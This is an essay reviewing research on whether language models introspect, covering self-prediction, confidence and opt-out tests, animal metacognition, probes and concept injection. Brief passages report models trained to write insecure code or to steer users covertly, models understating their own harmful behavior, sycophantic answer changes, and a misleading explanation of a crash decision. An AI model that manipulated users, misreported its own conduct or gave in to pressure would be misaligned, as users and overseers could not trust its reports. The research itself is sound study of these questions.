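A model can predict its own behavior better than another model can simply because it resembles itself more. Suppose two other models predict a target model's answers to 100 questions by giving their own answers. One agrees with the target on 60 questions and scores 60, while the other, a near-twin, agrees on 90 and scores 90, although neither has any information about the target. If the target scores 95 when predicting itself, its self-knowledge looks far greater in comparison with the first model than with the second.

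Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore ask whether a model predicts itself better than its similarity to other models would lead one to expect. They used grammar, because a researcher can measure a model's preferences without asking about them. A language model assigns a probability to any sentence, so for two sentences S₁ and S₂ that differ in one respect, its direct preference is

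log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

The researcher can also ask the model which sentence is better English and measure how strongly the model favors each reply. If the model uses its own probabilities for the sentences to reply, its replies should follow those probabilities more closely than they follow the probabilities of a nearly identical model.

Song and colleagues tested 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters. Some were versions of the same OLMo model that differed only in their random starting values. All the models judged grammar better than chance, both in their replies and in the probabilities they assigned, so they understood the questions. Yet the correlation between a model's replies and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. The replies correlated about as well with the probabilities of closely related models, and only 0.03 less with those of unrelated models. Once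 Song and colleagues adjusted for how similar two models' probabilities were, the correlation within a single model was, if anything, slightly lower than expected.

The same result held when models predicted the next word, even in random strings of words. Those strings have no correct next word, so models can't agree merely because they all know the right answer.

Matching the observer to the model for similarity would make a small advantage in self-prediction easy to miss. A perfect copy would predict the model exactly as well as the model predicts itself, however much access each has to its own states, so only the questions on which near-twins differ are informative. If they agree on 90 out of 100 questions and each reports its own answers perfectly, the model scores 100 on itself and its twin scores 90 on it, with the whole difference coming from ten questions.

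These results don't directly contradict those of Binder and colleagues, whose models also did badly before training, because Song and colleagues did not train their models to predict themselves. But the similarity objection applies to the comparison of Llama with GPT-4o, which come from different companies and differ in many ways. It applies less to the test with changed behavior, which compared GPT-4o before and after training on 1,000 extra examples. Those two versions are closely matched, and the later version's predictions fit its own behavior better than the earlier version's on the prompts where the two differed. The most useful next experiment would be to repeat the full training with two versions of OLMo, with each version predicting both itself and the other.

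*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* offers a reading that fits both sets of results. On this reading, language models model themselves better than they model others because each has access to its own learned abstractions, but this doesn't show that they are aware of how they process information.

### Temperature reports follow the text

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comşa and Shanahan (2025) defend a "lightweight" notion of introspection, under which a model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the description. In their example, a model writes a sentence about elephants and then correctly judges from the sentence whether its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are, was high or low.

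In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) reply with an example. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person correctly reports a fever, and the fever caused the report, but anyone else could have read the thermometer.

Four models from OpenAI and Google then wrote factual, ordinary or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) at temperatures from 0 to 2. Whatever the actual setting, the models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence. The models that wrote the sentences were no more accurate than other models that guessed the temperature from the same prompt and sentence.

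The effect of style is the stronger of these findings. In the comparison with other models, no model did better than chance, so the task could hardly have revealed an advantage. Temperature is also unusually hard for a model to determine about itself, because the software applies it after the network has computed its probabilities and the network never receives the setting. At best, a model could detect that it had assigned low probability to the words it produced, which would be evidence about itself that a different model lacks.

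Song and colleagues count a process as introspection only if it gives more reliable information about internal states than a third party could get with the same amount of computation or less. Because the third party may also prompt the model, this standard is very hard to meet for short answers. An observer can give Llama the unfinished sentence, read the second letter of its reply and almost always be right, using about as much computation as it takes to ask Llama the hypothetical question. By that standard, 48.5 percent accuracy looks like a failure, although Song and colleagues cite the result as evidence of privileged access. A model could more easily meet the standard by predicting a decision that normally takes it a long time to reach.

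### Tasks with no correct answer

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) includes such a decision in Introspect-Bench, a set of 796 test items. The benchmark uses open-ended tasks on which models give different answers, so that a model can't succeed by knowing the usual one. The model has to predict a particular word of its own reply, or work out which of several rewordings of a question led to a reply it gave. In another task, it writes ten clues to a secret word for a fresh copy of itself, but nearly every model scored above 90 percent, so the results are not very informative. The last task uses 196 ethical dilemmas on which three other models disagreed. The model predicts, without written reasoning, what it would choose after reasoning at length.

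Without special training, models predicted themselves better on average than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). This goes beyond what Binder and colleagues found in untrained models, but the observers were weaker because they had not learned from examples of the target's behavior and Naphade and colleagues did not match them for similarity. Models that gave their own answer to every question, regardless of which model it was about, would produce the same pattern.

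On the dilemmas, GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate answers were. Naphade and colleagues take this as definitive evidence that models have latent access to their own long-term behavior. However, they measured closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. If the model chooses option A 60 percent of the time after reasoning, an immediate answer that gives A a 95 percent probability scores 0.56, where lower is better, and one that gives it 50 percent scores 0.02. GPT-5.2's predictions could therefore have scored better than its immediate answers just by being less confident.

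Their own explanation also leaves room for doubt. Asking Qwen3-32B to predict its own decision spread its attention more widely over the dilemma, and they conjecture that this led to a more careful analysis. If so, the model may have learned more about the dilemma than about itself. It would help to test whether the model's predictions are just as good when it is asked how a careful AI assistant would decide. If they are, the reference to itself contributed nothing.

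### An observer that sees only the words

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) used an observer much simpler than a language model to re-examine a 2025 experiment by Ji-An and colleagues. In that experiment, researchers recorded Llama's internal activity as it read sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". They reduced the activity for each sentence to one number and labeled the sentence by whether the number fell in the higher or lower group. Llama then saw some labeled sentences and had to label new ones. Because the labels came from its own activity, success seemed to require access to that activity.

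Singh and colleagues trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, on Llama's representations of the words before it had processed them in context. With the same number of examples, the probe did as well as Llama or better. They found the same in a test where models had to predict how strongly they held to a known fact when the prompt contradicted it. Gemma 3 27B was right 48 percent of the time about how strongly it held to the fact and 42 percent about the influence of the false claim. A probe given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", reached 57 and 50 percent.

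A successful probe shows that the task can be done without privileged access, but not that Llama did it that way. In a more direct control, they derived new labels from an arbitrary direction in Llama's activity, unrelated to the sentences' meaning. Llama's internal states contained these labels just as they had contained the old ones, but Llama's accuracy fell almost to what it would have scored by always guessing the more common label.

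Aoki and colleagues removed the public evidence by telling a model to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. They also told it to maximize a score, without revealing that the score came from its internal activity. Across four models and three sets of sentences, a few effects were statistically significant, but they were small and inconsistent. This tests control, which may well be harder than reporting, since people who know they are hungry can't make themselves less hungry at will.

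### Explanations that help others predict

A model's self-knowledge might also appear in its explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models to make decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. Another model then predicted the decision for a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

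gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80 to 85 percent, the gain is 0.05 / 0.20, or 25 percent. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the gains ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 percent.

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whoever wrote it. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had made the same decision.

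| Family | Gain from own explanation | Gain from another family's |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |

A model's own explanations helped more than another model's did in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. Some of this lead may come from the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which the other model can't read. The Gemma 3 models don't write such reasoning, and their lead was the smallest, though still statistically significant.

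This is good evidence of a small advantage, though most of the benefit came from explanations that any capable model could have written. It is weaker evidence that the advantage comes from privileged access, because Mayne and colleagues deliberately took the replacement explanations from unrelated models. A model from the same family as the one that made the decision probably weighs age and blood pressure in much the same way, so its explanation might help just as much. Repeating the swap with explanations from a nearly identical model in the same family would test this.

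Explanations can also mislead. GPT-5.2 let a car run into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved into the men. Depending on the model, about 6 to 15 percent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

### Knowing what AI assistants usually do

A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls the evidence on privileged access mixed. This may be partly because the studies ask models to predict different things. Binder and colleagues asked about one short reply to one prompt, whereas Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked how often a model behaves in a certain way across many prompts. For example, they asked how often it abandons a correct answer under pressure from the user when the topic is law, and how often when it is physics.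 They tested nine kinds of behavior in twelve models, counting the same model with and without reasoning as two, and correlated the predicted rates with the measured ones.

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same model on "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
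| Other models on themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

Asking about AI agents in general worked at least as well as asking the model about itself. The 0.35 is a little inflated because it comes from averaging several models' answers, which removes noise. But individual models' answers also fit other models' behavior (0.25) almost as well as their own (0.27). The models behaved quite differently from one another on several of the tests, so each had distinctive behavior to know about. The most advanced models did no better.

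The word "you" had one effect, which was on estimates of harmful behavior. When models had only a description to go by, they gave rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

Results are similar when models are asked what would change their answers. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, added a misleading statement to a simple arithmetic problem. This changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten, though both models predicted that the addition would not change their answer. Zeng and colleagues score a model by how much better it predicts than a simple rule, such as always predicting no change. Training improved this score in three model families, but their tests across models found no consistent sign of privileged access.

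*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a two-way comparison like that of Binder and colleagues. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each learned to predict its own reactions to changed prompts and, in a separate run, the other's. In both cases, the other model predicted the reactions as well as the model itself did. This is strong evidence against privileged access in such tasks, because the two models come from different families, and each model's greater similarity to itself should have favored self-prediction.

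### Working out the answer and reading off a letter

Binder and colleagues suggest that their models succeed by *self-simulation*. Asked for the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", a model may internally produce "Fuji" and then read off the "u". This would explain why its predictions changed along with its behavior, since the changed model would be running the simulation. It would also explain the failures with long responses, because a model can't simulate a whole movie review while computing a single word. Blandfort and Pawar explain their own results similarly. No single computation inside a model contains the rate at which it gives in to users over hundreds of conversations, so the model can't read off that rate.

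Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation involves privileged access but deny that it is introspection in the strong sense, because the model takes the letter from the computation that produces its answer, not from a representation of that computation. They compare this with computer programs, all of which use the values in their memory, though only reflective programs can obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. In the game with two tokens, either program could predict its next key press by running its planner on an imagined screen, without any stored facts about its habits.

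*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that query a copy of themselves to find out what they would have decided without a biasing piece of information. This gives them accurate knowledge of their own behavior, but anyone with access to the model could send the same query. If this external query doesn't require a self-model, it is not obvious why running the same process inside the network would.

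However, a model that simulates itself does more than answer the original prompt. It has to represent "Fuji" as what it would say, without saying it, and use that to answer a different question. Briefly representing one of its own dispositions and using it in a prediction is most of what a functional self-model requires. People may know themselves in a similar way. Some philosophers think we answer "Do I believe it will rain?" by considering whether it will rain. Simulation also has an advantage over a stored self-description, which can become outdated.

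The functional definition also requires the agent to keep its representation of itself separate from its representation of everything else. The experiments so far don't show that models do this. Binder and colleagues also addressed the observers as "you", even though the correct answers described another model, so "you" did not have to mean the model reading the question. A model that gives its own answer no matter which model the question is about would do well on questions about itself without distinguishing itself from other models.

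A tester could check whether a model distinguishes itself from others by training it to answer questions about itself and a second model, under names that change from run to run. Suppose the model would say "Fuji", the second model would say "Kilimanjaro", and the question is what the second letter of each answer would be. If the model answers "u" for both, it is using its own computation to predict what any model would say. If it answers "u" for itself and "i" for the other, it may be keeping the two apart, or it may have memorized enough examples of each. The tester can then retrain the model's ordinary answers without mentioning either name. If the model keeps the two apart, its predictions about itself should change and those about the second model should not.

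## Confidence tests: knowing one's limits or judging the question

A model that can predict its answer to a question may still be unable to tell whether that answer is right. Confidence tests measure this ability to judge correctness, often by letting the subject decline questions and checking whether it declines the ones it would have got wrong. But the choice to decline doesn't show whether the subject judged its own knowledge or the question. A student who skips an exam question may have searched her memory and found nothing, or she may have recognized a kind of question that everyone gets wrong.

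Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. In *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (2009), the psychologist Robert Hampton distinguishes private ways of judging what one knows, which depend on privileged access to one's own mind, from public ways, which don't. For example, a psychologist asked whether they could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology can say yes without recalling anything, and a friend could say so just as reliably.

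### A dolphin with a third paddle

*The Cognitive Architecture of Uncertainty* (Smith, Jackson and Church, 2019) describes the first opt-out experiment with an animal, from 1995. A bottlenose dolphin called Natua heard a tone and touched one paddle if it was at 2,100 Hz and another if it was anywhere from 1,200 to 2,099 Hz. A third paddle let him skip the trial and move on to an easy one. He skipped most often at around 2,085 Hz, close to the limit of his ability to tell the tones apart, where he was most likely to be wrong. On such trials he also swam slowly, waggled his head and moved his jaw. Observers who didn't know the pitch rated this hesitation, and their ratings rose and fell with pitch much as his skipping did.

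The associative explanation is that answering difficult tones earns less reward. Suppose a right answer earns one fish, a wrong answer earns nothing, and skipping is worth 0.7 fish on average because an easy trial follows. A program stores the average reward for each paddle at each pitch it hears. For a very low tone, the "low" paddle earns nearly one fish. For a tone near 2,085 Hz, neither answer earns much more than half a fish, so the program skips the tones it can't hear reliably without storing any information about its hearing.

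Hampton adds two explanations. Natua may have learned to skip whenever he noticed himself hesitating. Or his responses may have competed, so that he touched the third paddle when he had no strong tendency to touch either of the others.

Smith and colleagues object that 2,085 and 2,100 Hz are only about an eighth of a semitone apart, so Natua could hardly have learned to treat the first as a separate, unrewarding stimulus. But the program attaches rewards to the pitch as heard, so it doesn't need to recognize 2,085 Hz. A pitch that sounds neither clearly low nor clearly high has brought little reward. Smith and colleagues also dismiss mathematical models of this kind as psychologically empty, because the same models would fit a person who is obviously aware of being unsure. They would, but this supports the critics' point that the pattern of skipping can't distinguish an animal that is aware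 of being unsure from a program that only attaches rewards to pitches.

Hampton suggests moving the task to a new range, with 3,100 Hz as the high tone and 2,200 to 3,099 Hz as the low ones. A dolphin that responds to its own uncertainty should immediately skip tones just below 3,100 Hz, while the program would first have to learn which new tones bring little reward.

### Deciding before the test appears

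In a 2001 experiment, Hampton had monkeys decide whether to take a memory test before they could see it. A monkey saw a picture and, after a delay, had to pick it out from other pictures. At the end of the delay, but before the choices appeared, the monkey could accept the test and earn a favorite food for a correct answer, or decline and get a less desirable food for certain. On some trials it had to take the test. The monkeys were more accurate on tests they had chosen to take than on tests they had to take.

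Suppose a monkey remembers the picture on 60 percent of trials and otherwise guesses among four choices. If it has to take every test, its accuracy is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.70. If it declines half of the tests where it has forgotten the picture, it takes 80 percent of the tests and its accuracy on those is (0.60 + 0.20 × 0.25) / 0.80 = 0.81. If it declined at random, its accuracy would stay at 0.70.

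In this design, the responses do not compete, and the monkey has no choices to hesitate over. Using new pictures every day also prevented any one picture from coming to signal poor reward. In later trials, the monkeys declined more often after longer delays, and they declined the vast majority of tests when there had been no picture to remember. Smith and colleagues write that on these blank trials the monkeys knew that they did not know, but a spectator watching the same screen could also have seen that there was no picture, and could have timed the delay. The difference between chosen and forced tests is better evidence, because those trials look the same to a spectator.

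A monkey might still notice that it had been restless or inattentive when the picture appeared, and decline the test for that reason. Hampton regards this as a narrow possibility. Researchers could test it with an outside-observer control, in which people watch videos of the monkey and predict which tests it will fail.

### Delayed feedback and new tasks

Researchers can also test the associative explanation by preventing the animal from learning how much reward each stimulus brings. In *Dissociating uncertainty responses and reinforcement signals in the comparative study of uncertainty*, Smith, Redford and colleagues withheld feedback until the end of a block of trials, then gave the animal all its rewards and penalties together, so it couldn't tell which stimulus had led to which outcome. Monkeys still declined difficult trials. In *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals*, Couchman,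 Coutinho and colleagues combined delayed and rearranged feedback with a series of very different tasks, so that associations from one task would be little help in the next.

Transfer to a new task doesn't exclude every simple rule. In one experiment that Hampton reviews, monkeys answered a question and then bet a large or small number of tokens on their answer. They bet sensibly, and still did when the task changed from perception to memory. But they also tended to answer slowly when they were wrong and to bet little after slow answers. A rule such as "bet little after a slow answer" would transfer to almost any task. A monkey that follows this rule uses information about itself, but an observer could get the same information by timing its answers.

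*Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* (2022) provides evidence against this rule. Monkeys showed their confidence by how long they would wait for a reward, and this wait was normally unrelated to how quickly they had answered. The two became related only when the experimenters disrupted an area of the prefrontal cortex, and even then the monkeys' confidence still predicted their accuracy to some extent. The monkeys could evidently use their own speed as a clue, but didn't normally rely on it.

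Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024) report in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* that researchers now agree that great apes and some macaques can monitor some of their own cognitive processes, but the evidence on capuchins is still unclear. Hampton (2019) came to think that some of this monitoring is based on private states.

An animal can be uncertain without representing that it is uncertain. It might feel anxious and avoid whatever makes it anxious. But in studies, monkeys with an impaired prefrontal area behaved as if they did not know things that they did know, which Subias and colleagues take as support for a process that monitors memory and is separate from memory itself. Monkeys also misjudge their own performance when indirect cues, such as the similarity of the choices, are misleading. People make similar mistakes, so sometimes relying on outside cues doesn't show that an animal lacks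 metacognition.

### Opt-out games for language models

Researchers can ask a language model how confident it is, or read the probability it gives to its answer. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, traces this work back at least to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), in which Kadavath and colleagues studied calibration, the match between a model's probabilities and how often it is right. A calibrated model is right on about 70 percent of the answers to which it gives 70 percent probability. Calibration doesn't show whether a model knows its own limits or only judges how hard the question is, because a model could be calibrated by giving 70 percent to every question that most models have a 70 percent chance of getting right.

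Ackerman borrowed the opt-out method from animal research because language models are trained on so much human writing about inner states that they can produce convincing self-reports by drawing on that text. In the Delegate Game, a model either answers a difficult question or passes it to a teammate whose earlier results it has been shown. The goal is for the team to get as many questions right as possible. Ackerman had already tested the model on the same questions, which made it possible to check whether the model delegated the ones it had gotten wrong.

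To control for difficulty, Ackerman adjusted for the question's topic, length and share of non-alphabetic characters, and for human difficulty ratings where they existed. For some models, the adjustment also included the model's own guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer. The remaining correlation with whether the model answered correctly never exceeded 0.3 for any of 17 models on four sets of questions. It reached nearly 0.5 when Ackerman replaced correctness with a measure of how evenly the model spread its probability over the options. Newer models generally did better.

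The models often relied at least as much on how difficult a question looked. Nearly 30 percent of the cues that predicted delegation pointed the wrong way. For example, several models delegated questions with numerical answers more often, although they did better than average on them. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its team's score above what the better player would have scored alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the sets. The option to delegate also competes with the answers, like the dolphin's paddles, but models could still succeed when Ackerman had them output only the decision whether to delegate.

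Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model knows which answer it would give. The model sees a question it has answered before, but not its earlier answer. It is told, truthfully or not, that the answer was wrong and that it must choose another. Since models sometimes change their answers anyway, Ackerman compared this with a version that told the model its earlier response was "lost in transmission". GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini changed their answers more often after being told they were wrong, on both sets of multiple-choice questions that Ackerman analyzed. When they changed, they tended to pick their original second choice, which random guessing wouldn't explain.

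But a model could do all this by taking the message as a hint that the obvious answer is wrong and picking the next most plausible option, without representing the obvious answer as its own. A useful control would be to tell the model that a different model had answered incorrectly. If it avoids its own first choice just as often, the reference to itself makes no difference.

### When two models fail the same questions

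Ackerman could control only for measured difficulty cues. Another model's results can reflect whatever else makes a question difficult, but using them as a control creates another problem.

Suppose models A and B try the same 100 questions and both get 80 of them wrong. Of the other 20, A gets 12 right that B gets wrong, and B gets 8 right that A gets wrong. A then retakes the test and may decline any question. It gains a point for each right answer, loses one for each wrong answer and gets nothing for a question it declines.

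| How A decides | Score |
|---|---|
| Answers everything | 12 − 88 = −76 |
| Declines the 80 that both models fail | 12 − 8 = +4 |
| Answers only the 12 it gets right | 12 − 0 = +12 |

A could go from −76 to +4 without self-knowledge, using only a list of questions that models generally fail. B could make those 80 decisions for A just as well. Self-knowledge can add only the last 8 points, all from the 20 questions on which the models' results differ. If a tester averages over all 100 questions, the 80 shared failures will hide most of any difference between A's knowledge of itself and B's knowledge of A.

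In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found about this much agreement among real models. They gave questions to Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B and recorded each model's internal activity at the end of each question, before it answered. They then trained linear probes to predict from this activity whether a particular model would answer correctly. For example, one probe might predict Llama's success from Llama's own activity, and another might predict it from Gemma's. If Llama's activity contains information about Llama's knowledge that Gemma's activity lacks, the first probe should do better.

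Each probe's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen question the model got right above one it got wrong, so 0.5 is chance. On the full sets of questions, a model's own activity generally predicted its correctness no better than other models' activity did. Gemma was an exception on factual questions, but its activity was also usually the best for predicting the other models' correctness, so it may simply have represented the questions better. The models' results agreed on about 80 percent of factual questions and 75 percent of mathematical ones.

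Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions where the two models' results differed. They didn't retrain the probes on them, because a probe could then have learned to predict the opposite of the other model's result. On factual questions, each model's own activity now predicted its results better than the other model's activity did, in all nine combinations of model and question set. The advantage was absent in the early layers and generally grew in later ones, which fits the idea that it comes from each model's retrieval of particular facts.

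There was no consistent advantage on mathematical questions. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of a math problem depends on its structure, which any model can detect, whereas success on a factual question depends on what a particular model has learned. This is plausible, though the models in a given pair differed on only 142 to 216 questions in one of the two math sets.

The factual advantage is statistically reliable but very small. In an analysis that also included the larger Qwen3-32B, the advantage for the three original models was between 0.015 and 0.034, averaged over layers. The published figures imply that their own probes scored only about 0.50 to 0.57 on the questions where results differed, compared with about 0.74 to 0.80 on the full sets. Most of what the probes could predict was therefore common to the models.

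The probe that predicts Llama's success from Gemma's activity may also do worse than it should. On questions that only one of the two models answers correctly, any sign in Gemma's activity that Gemma will be right misleads the probe about Llama. The comparison still shows that each model's activity contains information specific to that model, but part of the Llama probe's lead may come from information in Gemma's activity about Gemma's own success. To check this, a tester could predict Llama's success on these questions from Qwen's activity, since Qwen's results don't have to be the opposite of Llama's.

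### Whether models use what they know

A probe can find information in a model that the model never uses. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested whether self-knowledge affects decisions in 16 models, using about 250,000 evaluation instances. Its measures of confidence include bets, opt-outs, choices between an easy and a hard question, and requests for a tool or human help. (The benchmark is unrelated to *MIRROR on the Wall*, the test with colored cubes.)

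In the main experiment, each task had two parts on different subjects. Wang counted a subject as weak for a model if the model's accuracy in it was below that model's own median, and measured how often the model went ahead with a part in a weak subject and got it wrong.

| Condition | Confident failures in weak subjects |
|---|---|
| No extra information | 60.0% |
| Model sees its own scores | 60.5% |
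| Model sees its scores and is told how to act on them | 51.4% |
| An outside system enforces limits based on the scores | 14.3% |

Wang concludes that models partly know their limits but fail to act on that knowledge, and that outside control is the remedy. The last row is weak evidence about the models because the outside system makes the decision for them. If the system handed over every part in a weak subject, the failure rate would be zero by definition, whatever the model knew. The model would not have failed 38.7 percent of the parts the system did hand over.

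The first three rows are more informative. Showing a model its own scores in the prompt made no difference, but adding an instruction helped. This suggests that models can make some use of accurate information about themselves, but don't do so unless instructed.

Wang's evidence that the models already knew their limits is weaker. The benchmark's main measure of self-knowledge is the difference between a model's accuracy when it bets on its answers and its accuracy when it answers freely. Wang treats this gap as overconfidence, but it doesn't take the size of the bets into account. Another index subtracts from this gap the share of weak-subject parts without a confident failure. It is negative for 13 of the 16 models, which Wang takes to mean that they know better than they act. But for a given gap, a model that never failed would get the lowest value, and DeepSeek V3, which failed on every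 part in its weak subjects, got the highest.

Other results suggest that the models often overestimate their abilities. On tasks that combined two subjects, every model's average confidence was above 73 percent, but none was right more than 54 percent of the time. This overconfidence could explain why models fail to decline such tasks.

A variant with a partner could show whether a model lacks information about its own abilities or has it but doesn't use it. The tester would give the model two sets of scores, label one as its own and the other as a second model's, and ask it to assign each part of a task. The tester would swap the labels in half of the runs. A model that uses the scores should keep the parts where the scores labeled as its own are high. If it keeps too much for itself but does well when assigning work between two other models, it can read the scores and plan with them, and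 the failure is specific to information about itself.

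## Changing the model while its input stays the same

Most of the simpler explanations so far rely on something in the input, such as the wording of a question or the style of a text. Researchers can try to exclude all of these at once by altering the model and keeping its input the same. For example, a researcher can alter one of two copies of a model and then give both the same prompt. If only the altered copy reports an alteration, the prompt can't explain the difference.

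As *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out, psychologists can't set a particular representation in someone's head and then ask about it, so any disturbance has to come through what the person sees or hears.

The researcher changes something inside the model but still measures behavior, by reading the model's answer. A correct answer shows that the change affected what the model said, but not how. The change may have made certain words more likely without the model representing the change. The model can also write a few odd words, read them back, and infer that something is wrong.

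### Tendencies that training never named

In *Tell me about yourself*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of a tendency without ever describing it. One model learned to prefer risky gambles to smaller, certain rewards. When asked about its predisposition in choosing between lotteries, it answered "Risk-seeking", according to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Other models learned to write insecure code and then had to describe their code. Still others learned to get a user to say a secret word without saying it themselves, and then had to identify the word. The questions included no examples of the behavior, so the models couldn't find the answer in the prompt.

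Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated all three experiments on open models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025). After ordinary training, answers matched the trained tendency 100 percent of the time for gambling, 82 percent for code, and 72 and 68 percent for two secret words. The researchers then replaced the training with a single vector, a fixed list of numbers that they added to the model's internal activity whatever the prompt. With the vector, the figures were 100, 87, 66 and 61 percent, in the same order. The gambling and code vectors had little effect on each other's questions (10 to 22 percent), so there was no general "self-awareness" vector.

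A simple possible explanation is that the training gave the model a constant push toward risk. This would make it choose risky gambles and also answer "risk" to one of the questions, "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", which it had to answer in a single word. The description would be accurate because it has the same cause as the behavior, even if the model has no representation of how it behaves. A tester could check this by asking the altered model what a cautious pensioner or some other AI assistant prefers. If it answers "risk" for everyone, the training has changed its view of the world in general, including its answer about itself.

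### Five random weights

Such a general push could easily lead a model to name a one-word tendency correctly, so in *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained in more detailed preferences. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos, and Thor chose between refrigerators. The options differed in five attributes, each with a random weight between −100 and +100, and the decision-maker always took the option with the higher weighted sum. Suppose Macbeth gives size a weight of 80 and ceiling height a weight of −50, and two condos differ only in these attributes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first has size 0.9 and height 0.2, and the second has size 1.0 and height 0.8. The first scores 72 − 10 = 62 and the second 80 − 40 = 40, so Macbeth takes the first, which is smaller and has a lower ceiling.

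Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker. The training data did not include the attribute weights behind those choices. The researchers then had the models make new choices and used these to estimate the attribute weights the models were actually using, which correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, the researchers asked each model how heavily it weighted each attribute.

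| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports about other decision-makers | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The models can't have produced the results in the second row from common sense about condos, because the weights were random and the untrained models' reports barely correlated with them. The models also couldn't look back at their choices, because they never chose and reported in the same conversation. People's reports of the weights behind their own decisions have correlated with the actual weights at about 0.80 at best.

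However, the weights belonged to Macbeth. The prompts told the model to imagine being him, and it may have learned his tastes as it would learn any fact about a character, which would make them part of an environment model. A useful control would train a second copy to predict Macbeth's choices as an onlooker, with "he" in place of "you", and then ask it for his weights. If its reports are just as accurate, making the choices itself adds nothing to a model's accuracy. Plunkett and colleagues also leave open whether their models introspect at all, because training on choices may have disposed the models to give accurate reports as a side effect.

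The further training also improved reports about 100 decision-makers whose choices the models had never trained on, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model. Common sense may have helped, since it probably shaped both the choices and the reports. One could test this by measuring how well each model's reports predict the other model's weights.

### Injecting a concept

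Training takes time and changes a model in many ways. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, instead altered a model's activity while it was answering, a method he calls concept injection. To find the pattern for a word such as "bread", he recorded the model's activity just before it replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activity for other words. He then told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its mind, added the pattern to its activity, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what it was about.

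A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and reported a thought before mentioning that concept. The last condition excludes cases where the model notices a strange word in its own answer. In one such case, the model denied having an injected thought, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", and then corrected itself.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 percent of trials, at the best strength and with the injection about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. (A true false-alarm rate of 3 percent would still give a clean record about one time in twenty.) If half of all trials contain an injection, a model with these rates classifies

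0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 1.00 = 0.60

or 60 percent of them correctly, against 50 percent for a guesser. The low total hides how informative a "yes" is, since the model almost never says it without cause.

Injecting a pattern for "bread" makes a model more likely to say "bread", so Lindsey asked whether there was a thought, not only what the model was thinking about. Answering "yes" takes more than repeating the concept. The injection might also make "yes" more likely in general, so Lindsey asked unrelated questions whose answer is no during injection, and found no increase in "yes" answers. Random patterns had to be much stronger than concepts before the model detected any, and even then it detected only 9 in 100.

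The prompt mattered a lot. When Lindsey asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 responses suggested that the model had noticed the concept. He stresses that models usually fail, that injections never occur in ordinary use, and that the mechanism may be shallow and specialized. The model's remarks about how a thought felt may be confabulation. He also thinks real introspection requires a model to represent internally that it is having the thought, and says he has only indirect evidence of this.

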